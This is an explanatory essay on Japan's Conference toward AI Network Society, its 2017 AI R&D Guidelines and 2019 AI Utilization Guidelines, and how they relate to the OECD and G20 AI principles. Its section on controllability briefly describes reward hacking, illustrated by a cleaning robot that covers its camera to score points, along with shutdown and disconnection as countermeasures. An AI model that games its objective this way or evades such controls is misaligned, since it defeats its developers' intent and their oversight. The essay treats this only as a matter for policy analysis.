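# Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society and its AI guidelines

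## How the council began and what it first proposed, 2015–2017

The Conference toward AI Network Society (AIネットワーク社会推進会議) is a council of outside experts that advises the Japanese government on artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) convened it in October 2016. The Conference wrote two sets of guidelines, one for developers of AI (a draft of July 2017) and one for people and firms that use it (August 2019). A joint document from MIC and the economy ministry replaced both in 2024, but the council still exists. MIC's *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 ＡＩガバナンス検討会 構成員* (2026) lists the members of the council's AI governance committee on 7 August 2026. Some English texts call the Conference the "AI Network Society Promotion Council", another translation of the same Japanese name.

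Both sets of guidelines are soft law, meaning norms that a public body publishes and expects people to follow, but that carry no legal force or penalty of their own. MIC wanted other countries to take up the first set, whose full title is *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. The forums it had in mind were the Group of Seven (G7), in which Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United States coordinate policy, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that draws up common standards for economic policy, many of them non-binding.

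### The forerunners and "AI networking"

MIC's work on the subject began in early 2015 with the Study Group on the Vision of the Future in Relation to the Accelerating Intelligentization of ICT. According to *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, a 2018 journal article by the legal scholar Souichirou Kozuka, the group had twelve members, mostly engineers and economists with some people from industry, and no lawyers. It reported in June 2015. Its successor, the Conference on Networking among AIs, met from February to June 2016. It had 47 members, including a few lawyers, and three sub-groups, which dealt with the economy, with society and human beings, and with legal matters and risk. Much of what the later Conference worked with dates from those months.

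The central idea was "AI networking", the connection of AI systems to the internet and other networks, and through these to one another and to other kinds of system. Networks run on wired and wireless telecommunications, so Kozuka was not surprised that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) saw a leading role for itself. The experts also gave a substantive reason for this focus in MIC's *報告書２０１７（案）* (2017), a late draft of the Conference's *Report 2017*. They argued that once an AI system goes online, its effects grow and can spread over any distance at once. A fault in an isolated machine mostly stays there, while a fault in a connected one may cross a border immediately.

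The experts outlined four stages in the development of AI networks. In the first, a single AI system is online but works alone, which they thought was already happening. In the second, several systems coordinate their work over the network. In the third, sensors and actuators (devices that turn a signal into movement) connect AI networks to the human body and brain, extending what people can physically do. In the fourth, people and AI networks live together and cooperate smoothly in every part of society. The stages were a frame of reference for judging effects. They had no dates, and the third did not have to follow the second.

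The 2016 body's social ideal for the last stage was the Wisdom Network Society, or WINS (智連社会, *chiren shakai*), in which people live in harmony with AI networks and create, share and link data, information and knowledge freely and safely, which lets them cooperate across distance in every field. "Wisdom" here means the human ability to use data, information, knowledge and intelligence to imagine what people and society ought to be, and then to solve the problems that stand in the way. The experts insisted on distinguishing the physical AI network from the "wisdom network" of connected human abilities, because they wanted people to master the AI network and remain at the centre of society.

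The council described its vision in more detail through eight ideals. Several are typical of later AI charters: benefits for everyone, human dignity and individual autonomy, controllability and transparency, and innovative research with fair competition. Others are more particular to this project, such as a democratic say for stakeholders in how AI networks develop, harmony between physical space and cyberspace, lively local communities, and international cooperation on global problems.

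Kozuka found WINS too abstract, and perhaps too idealistic, to serve as a policy goal. He also saw merit in it, because guidelines built on a vision of society were more than a compromise among interested parties. Both judgements seem fair. But developers could learn very little from the concept about what to do in practice, so the experts needed a list of principles.

### The Takamatsu proposal

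They published a first list in an interim report on 15 April 2016. Japan chaired the G7 that year, and MIC presented the list to the group's ministers for information and communications technology when they met in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April. The Japan Times had reported the plan to present it beforehand, mentioning the recent victory of Google's AlphaGo over a Go grandmaster and a government estimate that AI would yield an economic return of around ¥121 trillion in Japan by 2045.

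Sanae Takaichi, then the minister for internal affairs and communications, gave her colleagues a single page, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline*. It contained eight principles for research and development of AI "to be networked":

- **Transparency:** it should be possible to explain and verify how the AI network system behaves.
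- **User assistance:** the system should help users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
- **Controllability:** humans should be able to control the system.
- **Security:** the system should be robust and dependable.
- **Safety:** the system should not endanger the lives or bodies of users and third parties.
- **Privacy:** the system should not infringe the privacy of users and third parties.
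- **Ethics:** research and development should respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
- **Accountability:** researchers and developers should be accountable to users and others with a stake.

MIC cited the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security as a precedent. Takaichi asked the G7 countries to lead an international discussion, with help from the OECD and similar bodies, toward similarly non-binding guidelines. The participating countries agreed to further talks, according to *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a set of slides by a MIC official. *Report 2017* gives much the same account. Both sources come from the ministry that made the proposal, and neither states that the ministers adopted the eight principles.

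None of the eight principles deals with how AI systems connect to one another, although this was MIC's own field and its reason for taking up the subject. The Conference addressed this in 2017 by adding a ninth principle, on collaboration.

### An informal council with a wide range

To prepare a text for these talks, MIC reorganised the 2016 body into the Conference toward AI Network Society, which first met on 31 October 2016. According to Kozuka, the Conference had 34 members and four advisers. It had two committees, one for the R&D principles and one to assess the impact and risks of AI networking. By June 2017 the Conference and the committees had each met five times.

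Osamu Sudo chaired the Conference. Susumu Hirano headed the committee on R&D principles, which did most of the work on the draft guidelines, and he was one of two members who presented that work at an OECD forum in November 2016. Both men were still members in March 2025, when the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' membership list, *AI ネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2025), named Sudo as chair and Hirano as vice-chair, both professors at Chuo University in Tokyo. The Conference included academics, companies and consumer representatives from the start. The 2025 list has professors of law and economics alongside people from Sony, Google, Microsoft and Shufuren, a federation of housewives that campaigns for consumers. Kozuka, who wrote the 2018 study of the guidelines, was also a member by then.

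The Conference had little formal legal standing. Japanese ministries usually take important bills and policies to statutory councils (*shingikai*), which exist under an act or ordinance and answer questions from the minister. For narrower topics, a senior official, such as the head of a bureau, can call an ad hoc study group with no statutory basis. Kozuka explains that the Conference was less formal still, because it was administered by the policy research arm of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), the Institute for Information and Communications Policy, rather than by a section of the ministry proper. MIC's *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017) named the institute as the organiser. Kozuka connects this informality with the choice of soft law, since MIC would have had to use a formal council, or at least a study group, if it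 had wanted to change a statute.

The informal setting left members free to write about subjects outside MIC's remit, such as self-driving vehicles and medical care. Kozuka suspects that the institute's role made this easier. Other parts of government were responsible for these subjects and were studying them too. The health ministry had its own forum on AI in medicine, which reported in June 2017. A study group at the transport ministry looked at liability for accidents with automated vehicles, and concluded in March 2018 that the existing compensation scheme needed some changes but no radical overhaul. In April 2018 the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, opened a study group on principles for a human-centred AI society. Its work was very close to what the Conference had just done, and it received the Conference's draft as material for discussion.

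Kozuka describes these overlaps as conflicts in a bureaucracy that had long thought it indecent to intrude on another agency's territory. But some of the same people worked across these institutions. According to *Report 2017*, five members of the Conference or its committees had also sat on an earlier Cabinet Office panel on AI and society, and one of the Conference's advisers chaired the government's council on AI technology strategy.

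### Scenarios of benefit and risk

The impact committee imagined particular uses of AI and asked what could go well or badly. The 2016 body had already done this for risks, in twenty scenarios about robots. The new committee also considered benefits, and by mid-2017 it had covered ten uses, from farming to bank lending, in a preliminary assessment meant to inform the guidelines for developers. It had also begun a second series from the user's point of view, mainly to inform later guidance for users. Three of the twelve fields in that series were ready: town planning, health and goods.

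For disaster response, for example, the committee first assumed that each AI system was online but worked alone. A survivor's phone or wearable device could call for rescue as the person's condition changed, and drones could search places that people cannot easily see. The risks at this stage were that a wrong inference might prevent a needed rescue call, or that a drone might fail because the network was down or someone had hacked it.

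The committee next considered what would happen if the systems coordinated. They could match rescuers, ambulances and supplies to needs across the whole disaster area in real time. But people who did not use AI might be given lower priority for rescue or left out altogether. One system might keep requesting too much for its own users and make the result worse for everyone. False rumours might corrupt the information that all the systems relied on. The remedies the committee listed included common interfaces between systems and limits, set in advance, on which decisions people would leave to AI.

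The same exercise revealed a privacy problem in town planning. Data from smart electricity meters can show whether anyone is at home, so automated patrols could use it to watch over empty houses. If the data leaked, criminals could also use it.

The comparison of the two stages is the most useful part of this work because it turns AI networking from a slogan into a claim about where new risks come from. Inspecting any single system, for example, would probably not reveal the risk that people without AI are excluded. The risk assessment stayed qualitative, though. *Report 2017* presents the scenarios as illustrations, and its summaries list what someone should evaluate, such as the chance of a wrong inference, but give no estimates.

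### What the public consultations changed

The Conference consulted the public twice. The first round, from 28 December 2016 to 31 January 2017, covered a list of issues for the guidelines, before a full draft existed. Businesses raised objections in this round. The Japan Association of New Economy (JANE), an industry association, wrote on the closing day that AI innovation needs a free and open environment, and that third-party certification and duties to provide information could discourage developers. JANE thought it better to address privacy at the end-use stage than during development. It also wanted MIC to explain how AI differed from existing information systems, even if MIC could not clearly define AI.

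After considering the comments as a whole, the Conference settled several points, which *Report 2017* records. It made explicit that the guidelines were non-binding and set out matters that deserve developers' attention. What developers could be expected to do might vary with the technology. The guidelines would cover only AI systems capable of connecting to a network. The Conference also said it would consider how to divide responsibility fairly between developers and users, and look into separate guidance for users. JANE could be content with much of this, but the draft kept a privacy principle for developers.

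In March 2017, between the two consultations, MIC held an international symposium at the University of Tokyo, with speakers from European governments, the OECD and American technology companies. According to MIC, the participants broadly agreed that soft law was the right approach. The second consultation, on the draft report and guidelines, ran from 14 June to 7 July and led only to small amendments, such as added explanations.

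The definition of AI was harder to settle. Some people wanted to restrict the guidelines to AI with human-like autonomy, and others wanted to restrict them to narrow systems with none. The Conference defined "AI software" by function, as software that changes its own outputs or programs during use, by learning or similar means. This definition covered the machine learning of the day and could also cover artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to handle a wide range of unfamiliar problems. Most members wanted to include general AI. They argued that experts disagreed about when it would arrive, that the line between narrow and general systems was blurred, and that public fears about general AI needed an answer. A minority replied that general AI was far off, and that rules for it were unnecessary and might restrict the freedom of research.

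Preferred Networks, a Tokyo machine-learning company, criticized the test for the opposite reason. In *「人間中心のAI社会原則検討会議」に対する意見* (2018), addressed to the Cabinet Office's study group, it objected that the definition covered information systems in general. For example, Japanese typing software, which converts phonetic script into characters, reorders its suggestions based on the user's earlier choices, and shopping sites adjust to each customer's tastes. If the Conference meant to include all of these, the company argued, it should drop the vague word "AI" and write principles for information systems as such. JANE had asked for the same distinction more than a year earlier. The Conference singled out software that learns because it may change in ways its developer can neither foresee nor restrain, but that reason has little force for a program that reorders a list of characters.

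## The guidelines for developers (2017) and for users (2019)

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications released the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions* (the R&D Guidelines) on 28 July 2017, together with the Conference's *Report 2017*. The nine principles attract attention because they look like rules, but Kozuka insists that they are only one part of the document, which also contains a set of basic philosophies, definitions and a commentary. Most of what a developer could act on is in the commentary.

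In the guidelines' philosophies, the Conference committed to a human-centred society and to balancing the benefits of AI networks against their risks, while fully respecting academic freedom and freedom of expression. It did not want to favour any particular technology or overburden developers, and it promised to keep revising the text.

Because the guidelines for developers would not be binding, the Conference addressed them to every developer, but it excluded work in closed spaces such as laboratories and secure sandboxes (isolated test environments). The principles apply once developers connect a system to a network. A late draft from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications recorded a minority objection to covering general AI. The Conference removed that record from the final text but kept general AI in the definition.

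### Nine principles for developers

The Conference added collaboration to the eight principles of 2016, and it is the only one of the nine that mainly concerns the benefits of AI. Developers should pay attention to whether their systems can connect to and work with others. According to the commentary, they should also share relevant information, follow international standards where these exist, open up interfaces and protocols, and license any patents that a standard depends on openly and fairly. They should also watch for unintended effects when their systems connect to those of other developers.

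Six principles mainly concern risk, beginning with transparency. According to the full text from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, this principle applies to systems that might affect a person's life, body, freedom, privacy or property. Under the same text, developers need not disclose algorithms, source code or training data. Kozuka expects the most trouble with systems that teach themselves. He reads the principle as requiring developers to ensure that, after an accident, it is possible to trace how the system learned to do harm. His reading is stricter than the commentary, in which the Conference asked only for what is reasonable given the technology and its use.

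The Conference came closest to technical research on AI safety in its principle of controllability. Under the guidelines, developers should assess the risk of losing control before release, through verification and validation. Verification checks that a system is formally consistent, and validation checks that its behaviour is appropriate. A system can pass the first check and fail the second through reward hacking, in which it formally achieves its goal but defeats the developer's intention. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no dirt might cover its own camera. The Conference named this risk and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and five co-authors. It also named the risk that a system will drift into unintended behaviour as it learns in use.

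The Conference suggested looking for such behaviour in a laboratory or sandbox before release. It also asked developers to make sure that supervision and countermeasures will be effective. Supervision means monitoring and warnings by people or by another AI system that they can trust, and countermeasures include shutting the system down, disconnecting it from the network and repairing it. Disconnection is relevant to the Conference's concern with AI networking because it can keep a fault from reaching other machines. But developers need to ensure all this only as far as their chosen technology allows, so a developer whose system is hard to stop could use that difficulty as an excuse. The commentary also contains no test for whether another AI can be trusted.

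The safety principle covers systems that could injure people or damage property through actuators. The Conference distinguished intrinsic from functional safety. Intrinsic safety reduces the hazard itself, such as the kinetic energy of a moving part. Functional safety adds a device that controls the hazard, such as automatic brakes. A delivery robot whose motor is too weak to exceed walking pace has some intrinsic safety. A faster robot that brakes when it detects a child depends on functional safety, and the protection fails if the detection fails. The difference matters more for AI than for ordinary machines because learning may change the software that detects the child, but not the power of the motor.

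Some machines may also have to choose whom or what to protect first in an accident. The Conference asked developers of such systems to explain their design, and the reasons for it, to users and other stakeholders, but did not propose an order of priority. It also recommended consulting international safety standards, though Kozuka found it unclear which standards the Conference meant.

For security, developers should protect information as usual, and also consider whether outsiders could take control of a system and whether it would survive physical attacks and accidents. They should also assess the likely impact on privacy in advance. The Conference counted personal data, the secrecy of communications and the peace of a person's private life as privacy. Under the ethics principle, developers should take particular care with AI that connects to the brain or body, and try to prevent unfair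 discrimination caused by prejudice in training data.

The last two principles, user assistance and accountability, are meant to make AI more acceptable to its users. To assist users, developers should provide interfaces that are easy to operate, with sensible default settings, understandable options and warnings in an emergency, and make their systems easier for vulnerable people to use. To be accountable, they should give users the information they need to choose and use a system, explain its technical characteristics, and seek stakeholders' views.

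The wording is mild throughout. Most of the principles ask developers to "pay attention" to something or take it into consideration, and the commentary describes even the concrete measures as desirable efforts.

### Liability, enforcement and the case for soft law

Kozuka thought the drafters had carefully avoided the subject of liability. They mentioned "risk" several times but did not address who pays when a system causes harm. A lawyer might still see possible liability where a developer had skipped the advance testing the Conference recommended, but the drafters apparently did not want to prejudge such cases.

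He also found nothing on enforcement. Under the guidelines, developers should build safety, security and privacy into their systems "by design", but the text specifies no consequences for those who do not. In December 2016 the secretariat, at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, had listed how to make the principles effective, and how to use markets to do so, among the main issues for the guidelines. The nearest equivalent to enforcement in the final text is an annex in which the Conference expects standards bodies to publish recommended models and stakeholders to share best practices.

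Kozuka also worried that the emphasis on explanation could imply that developers are responsible only for explaining how a system works, while users, once informed, bear all the risk of the outcome. But accountability also includes being answerable for results, so a provider may have to take responsibility for them, depending on the circumstances, whether or not it has explained the system.

The Conference's *Overview of 2019 Report* (2019) adopted a broader definition of accountability. It includes making clear who is responsible, explaining the meaning of a judgement and the reason for it, and providing compensation where needed, so as to gain the understanding of the person affected. This definition covers much of what Kozuka had found missing, but it still gives an injured person no legal claim, and the words "where needed" are open to dispute.

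The argument for a voluntary text in 2017 was that AI technology was still developing, so international guidelines should not aim to introduce regulation. The government later gave fuller reasons in the AI Guidelines for Business, which replaced both sets of guidelines. In the 2025 edition, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the economy ministry argued that law lags behind the speed and complexity of AI development and that detailed obligations might inhibit innovation. They preferred to set goals and encourage voluntary efforts to reach them.

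Kozuka similarly explains the choice as a response to the fear that early regulation could stifle a developing technology. He adds that some European countries have used strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove fault, to win public consent to new technologies. Japan has rarely done so, with mining and nuclear power among the exceptions. He calls the R&D Guidelines "state-induced self-regulation" and contrasts them with the Asilomar AI Principles, which academics and industry leaders drew up privately.

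Kozuka therefore asks why the state needed to be involved at all if the text was not supposed to have legal consequences. His tentative answer is that the guidelines might serve as a "safe harbour". A developer who followed them would not be fully exempt from liability, but could show that it had no bad motive. Because developers sell networked AI across borders, the safe harbour would have to be international, which fits MIC's diplomatic ambitions. The idea is plausible for the more concrete measures, since a company can produce records of a sandbox test or a privacy assessment. It works less well for a principle that calls only for attention, because almost any developer could claim to have paid attention and a court would learn little from the claim.

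### Why users needed their own guidelines

A developer cannot settle everything before release if a system keeps learning afterwards from data its users supply. The Conference therefore wanted a second text, for users, and also hoped to clarify what developers, users and data suppliers could expect of one another. Its *Draft AI Utilization Principles* appeared on 17 July 2018. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published the final AI Utilization Guidelines (the Utilization Guidelines) on 9 August 2019, as a practical reference for companies writing their own principles under the government's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI.

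"User" has a wide meaning here, because it includes firms that sell AI services to others. The 2019 text defines these roles:

- **Developer:** someone who carries out research and development of AI systems.
- **AI service provider:** a user who, as a business, provides others with AI services or related services such as updates and additional training.
- **Business user:** someone who uses AI in their work without providing it to others as a service. The category includes non-profit professionals and public authorities.
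- **Consumer user:** any other end user.
- **Data provider:** someone who supplies data from which another party's AI system learns.
- **Third party:** someone whose rights or interests are affected by AI that others use.

One company can hold several roles. The Conference also adjusted its expectations to how much control people have over the AI. A business that does not operate its own AI may be unable to monitor it closely, but should promptly ask the developer or service provider to act if something goes wrong. Consumers who run a system themselves may have to take as much care as a provider.

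The 2018 draft had one more category, "indirect users", who receive a service from someone who uses AI. The Conference's examples were a patient whose doctor uses a medical AI service and a loan applicant whose bank uses AI to assess applications. The final text drops this category, although its definition of a third party is wide enough to cover such people. The draft's accountability principle also named indirect users among those to whom businesses should answer, and the final version does not. But the 2019 definition of accountability centres on the person whom a judgement affects, which is probably more useful to a rejected applicant than being named as an indirect user.

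### Ten principles for users

The ten principles are proper utilization, data quality, collaboration, safety, security, privacy, human dignity and individual autonomy, fairness, transparency, and accountability. Many restate the developers' principles from the user's side. The Conference expected users to select the relevant principles according to their purpose and the social context, and then decide how far to apply them. This flexibility makes sense for a text that covers both medical diagnosis and smart speakers, but it also lets a company leave out an inconvenient principle.

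The principle of proper utilization adds the most, because it deals with human intervention. Under it, businesses should have a person decide whether and how to use an AI system's judgement where this is necessary and possible. The 2018 draft suggested considering the rights and interests at stake, the reliability of the AI compared with a human, the time available, and the ability that users can be expected to have. These criteria would lead to very different results for early fire detection and a hiring decision, for instance.

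The Conference also recognized that human control may be only nominal, since people may stop disagreeing with the AI. It advised businesses to specify in advance which points a person should judge, on the basis of explanations from the AI. They could also have another AI system check the result, or vary the inputs slightly to see how the system behaves. These precautions are useful, but they depend on an AI that can explain its results.

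Under data quality, users and data providers should consider whether data are accurate and complete. They should also set a minimum level of accuracy beforehand and retrain the system if it falls below that level. The threshold should reflect how often the system might infringe people's rights, how serious the infringements would be, what the technology can achieve and what it would cost to maintain accuracy. "Accuracy" here includes whether a system produces violent language or hate speech. The Conference also warned that inaccurate or inappropriate data can make a system less secure.

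The 2017 guidelines for developers included fairness in the ethics principle, and the 2019 guidelines for users made it a separate principle. Under the 2019 guidelines, businesses should check whether training data represent the population properly and whether they contain social prejudice. The learning algorithm can also cause bias, because machine learning tends to reflect the majority better than minorities. One example is a system that judges from camera images whether someone might commit a crime. Its operators should avoid targeting the residents of particular districts, and the people who label the images should not rely on personal impressions. The guidelines also include human intervention as a safeguard.

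The draft's fairness principle covered only discrimination against individuals. In the final version, the Conference added groups and acknowledged that fairness has several criteria, but it did not choose between them. The criteria can conflict. For example, a bank that treats applicants with similar finances alike may still reject one group far more often than another.

### A driverless taxi

The draft's chart of roles includes a driverless taxi service. The car manufacturer is a developer, and also an AI service provider if it supplies updates or additional training after selling the cars. The taxi company is an AI service provider because it uses the cars to sell rides. The passenger is an end user, usually a consumer, and a pedestrian the car might hit is a third party. Another firm would be a data provider if it supplied driving data to train the cars.

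In 2019 the Conference toward AI Network Society worked through a model case of autonomous driving, which shows how the principles would apply to such a service. The vehicle as a whole should be designed to remain safe if the AI fails, perhaps by slowing down and pulling over. The manufacturer would do most of this work. The taxi company should plan what to do if a car injures someone, and give passengers the information they need.

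The Conference used firmer language than usual about humans taking over from AI. If a person is to take control under certain conditions, it must be clear beforehand who is responsible before, during and after the switch. The service provider should explain the conditions and the procedure to end users and give any necessary training. The Conference advised consumers to acquire the knowledge and skills they would need. This is reasonable for the owner of a private car but hardly for a taxi passenger, who may not have a driving licence. A taxi company would realistically need its own staff to take over, in the car or remotely.

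The manufacturer should provide updates, and warn end users about a known problem until the update is ready. But updating one system can make it conflict with others. The Conference gave the example of a household robot that no longer works properly with a newly updated appliance. A taxi company could face the same problem if it updated its cars but not its dispatch system.

For transparency, the manufacturer and the taxi company should keep enough records of the AI's inputs and outputs to investigate an accident and prevent another. An injured pedestrian should receive an explanation from whoever is responsible, and compensation where needed. The guidelines do not specify whether the manufacturer or the taxi company is responsible. In 2019 the Conference still listed the sharing of responsibility for harm caused by AI as a subject for future study.

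Collaboration matters when the taxi meets other autonomous vehicles. The companies should support common data formats and protocols so that the cars can coordinate, for example over which goes first at a junction. They should also analyse how a fault in one car might spread through the whole system, share that analysis with their partners and prepare a response.

### The Conference's own list of trade-offs

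The taxi's records also show why it is hard to satisfy every principle at once. More extensive logs help investigators, but they cost more and create greater worries about security and the privacy of people whom the cameras capture. The Conference listed several other conflicts:

- Stronger protection of privacy can reduce accuracy, because distinctive data become harder to obtain.
- Making AI more explainable can reduce its accuracy, raise its cost and cause concern about security and privacy.
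- Collecting enough data to represent everyone can also increase the risks to security and privacy.
- Removing bias from an algorithm can reduce accuracy by distorting the data.

The last conflict, between accuracy and removing bias, is less simple than the Conference's summary suggests. If past decisions were prejudiced, a system that reproduces them will score well on accuracy when its developers test it against those same decisions, so some of the accuracy lost by removing bias may not be worth keeping.

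The Conference advised users to consider these trade-offs when deciding which measures to take and how far to take them. A taxi company, for example, would have to decide for itself how much footage of pedestrians to keep, within the limits of Japan's personal information law.

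## From Japanese drafts to OECD and G20 principles, 2017–2019

MIC wrote its draft for an international audience and spent three years taking it to meetings abroad. Kozuka thought this exceptional, because Japan has usually been reactive and selective when countries try to harmonise their laws. He also looked for Japanese cultural influence in the R&D Guidelines, since people often say that the Japanese love robots, but found none. MIC wanted to lead a global debate, and distinctively Japanese content would not have helped it do so and might have hindered it.

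The OECD was a sensible place to take a non-binding text. Fumio Shimpo, a member of the Conference, pointed out in an article published by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications that the OECD's privacy guidelines are also non-binding, yet legislators in many countries have drawn on their eight principles.

### Tokyo, Turin and Paris

At the Tokyo forum of 13 and 14 March 2017, MIC could show an unfinished draft to people who would soon work on the same subject elsewhere. According to the programme from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2017), Hirano was to present the planned guidelines on the first day. The other speakers included Wonki Min, a South Korean deputy minister who chaired the OECD's committee on digital economy policy, and Anne Carblanc, who headed the OECD division for the same field. An adviser to Italy's minister of economic development was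 to describe the G7's work on AI, which Italy would host that autumn. Another speaker, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which published a competing list, the Asilomar AI Principles.

The G7 ministers for information technology and industry met in Turin in September 2017 and declared that they shared a vision of "human-centric" AI that drives innovation and growth. Tsuchiya quotes an annex to the declaration in which they traced the debate back to Takamatsu and named the Conference's R&D Guidelines. Seven governments agreed to this text at the time, so it is good evidence that Japan had opened the discussion. But the ministers cited the guidelines only as an example of how countries were exchanging views. Takaichi had wanted common guidelines, while the ministers recognised only a need for more information sharing and discussion.

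On 26 and 27 October 2017 the OECD and MIC held a conference in Paris called "AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies", where two members of the Conference presented the R&D Guidelines. The official background to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which contains the OECD's own AI principles, lists this event among the work that convinced the organisation of the need for an international policy on AI.

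Meanwhile, G7 leaders agreed on a common vision for AI at their 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, and on 6 December 2018 Canada hosted a conference for governments, companies and other interested groups. According to the Conference toward AI Network Society, experts prepared discussion papers on four topics: AI for society, innovation, accountability and the future of work. Japan and Canada took charge of accountability. Kozuka had found this concept weak in the 2017 guidelines, and the Conference broadened its definition in August 2019. Japan's work with Canada may have contributed to that change, which would mean Japan was adopting ideas from abroad as well as contributing its own.

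### The OECD's expert group

In May 2018 the OECD's digital committee agreed to form an expert group, AIGO, to work out what principles would foster the adoption of AI and trust in it. AIGO had more than fifty members from governments, business, trade unions, civil society and universities. It met four times. The first meeting was in Paris on 24 and 25 September 2018, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* by the Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC). The last was in February 2019.

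Min chaired the OECD's expert group on AI. Japan's two members were Sudo, who chaired the Conference, and Hirano, who headed its committee on R&D principles. The OECD's *List of participants in the OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)* also thanks Kentaro Kotsuki, a research director at the MIC institute that ran the Conference, for contributing. Another MIC official, Nobuhisa Nishigata, worked for the OECD as an AI policy analyst from 2017 to 2021 and, according to his OECD profile, helped formulate the principles.

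Japan was well placed, but so were others. The United States had three members and the European Commission two. The managing director of IEEE, the engineers' association, had a seat, as did staff of IBM, Microsoft, DeepMind and OpenAI.

The most direct evidence of Japan's part in the drafting is Chuo University's account of AIGO's second meeting, held on 12 November 2018. According to *Prof. Hirano and Prof. Sudoh attend the meeting of the AI expert* (2019), Hirano and Sudoh outlined the R&D Guidelines and the 2018 draft for users, described the discussions at the Cabinet Office, and pressed the group to reflect the Japanese suggestions in the OECD's draft. The university adds that members from overseas recognised Japan's contribution and that the meeting was a great success.

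Chuo employed Hirano and was about to employ Sudo, so some warmth in its account is to be expected. More importantly, the university does not identify any suggestion that AIGO accepted. The group had met to look at draft principles, so a draft already existed when Sudo and Hirano spoke. AIGO heard their proposals while the text could still change, but it is unclear what happened to the proposals afterwards.

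### The Recommendation and the G20

The digital committee approved a draft on 14 and 15 March 2019, and ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May. AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported that all 36 OECD members signed up, along with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania. The OECD describes the Recommendation as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the OECD relies on reviews and on countries sharing information about their policies.

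Japan chaired the Group of Twenty (G20) in 2019, which gave it a way to reach large economies outside the OECD, such as China and India. The G20's ministers for trade and the digital economy met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June and attached a set of AI principles to their statement. The leaders welcomed the principles at their Osaka summit later that month.

According to 上河辺's *AI に関する国際的なルールメイキングと生成 AI のインパクト* (2023), the Japanese government had proposed its own Social Principles of Human-Centric AI to the G20. But the G20 drew the text of its principles from the OECD Recommendation, so any Japanese influence on their wording was indirect and depended on how much Japan had shaped the OECD text. As chair, Japan could also put AI on the agenda and help twenty governments reach an agreement.

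### Nine principles beside five

The OECD expanded some of its headings in 2024. The original five, which the OECD (2022) listed in a set of slides, cover:

- growth that is sustainable, includes everyone and improves well-being
- fairness and human-centred values
- transparency, including the ability to explain results
- safe, secure and robust systems
- accountability

Seven of the nine Japanese principles have at least a partial match among them.

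| R&D Guidelines (2017) | Closest OECD principle (2019) | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Transparency and explainability | The OECD also wants people to know when they are dealing with AI and to be able to challenge its results |
| Safety | Robustness, security and safety | The Japanese principle is about harm through actuators; the OECD's is about AI systems in general |
| Security | Robustness, security and safety | Very similar in aim |
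| Controllability | Robustness, security and safety (in part) | The Japanese commentary covers shutdown and repair; the OECD made these explicit only in 2024 |
| Privacy | Human-centred values and fairness | A separate principle in Japan, one value among several at the OECD |
| Ethics | Human-centred values and fairness | The OECD adds the rule of law, democratic values and labour rights |
| Accountability | Accountability | The Japanese text emphasises information and dialogue; the OECD emphasises responsibility for proper functioning |
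| Collaboration | None | |
| User assistance | None | |

Collaboration, the principle closest to MIC's original idea of AI networking, has no clear counterpart in the OECD principles. The OECD added a reference to interoperability in 2024, but it meant that different countries' rules should work together, while the Conference meant that machines should. User assistance is also missing, since the OECD wants people to receive understandable information and governments to build up skills but has no principle about easy interfaces or sensible default settings.

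These gaps matter because shared unusual principles would be the best evidence that the OECD borrowed from Japan. Almost anyone writing about AI in 2018 would have included transparency, so its presence in both texts is weak evidence. If the OECD had also adopted a principle on connections between AI systems, Japan would have been the obvious source. The OECD adopted no such principle, but AIGO could still have taken the general ideas from Japan and dropped the more specialised ones.

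The OECD also made inclusive growth and sustainability a separate principle, while the Conference had expressed its hopes for society in its philosophies. The Recommendation adds five recommendations to governments, on research investment, the digital ecosystem for AI, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international cooperation. The OECD principles apply to everyone who plays an active role in an AI system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. The R&D Guidelines covered only developers, so the OECD's scope is closer to that of the two Japanese drafts together.

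### Influence on the agenda and on the wording

People who credit Japan often credit it with putting AI on the international agenda. Jerry Sheehan, the OECD's director for science, technology and innovation, told Japan SPOTLIGHT in March 2024 that the OECD's work on AI began as early as 2016, "with a good push from Japan". Japan's delegation to the OECD also dates the country's active support to 2016, in *OECD recommendation on Artificial Intelligence adopted (22 May 2019)* (2019). The University of Tokyo's *Pathways to AI Governance Coordination* goes further and credits the Takamatsu proposal with spurring international attention to AI governance.

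Two of these sources are Japanese institutions, and Sheehan was speaking to a Japanese magazine. But their account fits the Turin annex and the jointly organised conference in Paris, so the claim about the agenda is well supported. The OECD might have taken up AI anyway, perhaps a year or two later, since many organisations were then writing principles.

Influence on the wording is much harder to establish. Yoichi Iida (2025), an adviser to MIC who chairs the OECD's digital policy committee, drew a timeline in which the MIC and Cabinet Office texts appear as "input" to AIGO and the OECD principles. The word is accurate, but AIGO and the OECD could have received the texts without using them. Showing that a phrase came from Japan would require successive drafts or a record of who proposed what. In its official history of the Recommendation, the OECD mentions input from a broad range of sources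 but no national code. It describes *Scoping the OECD AI Principles*, its paper on AIGO's deliberations, as presenting a common understanding of AI systems and a framework for their life cycle.

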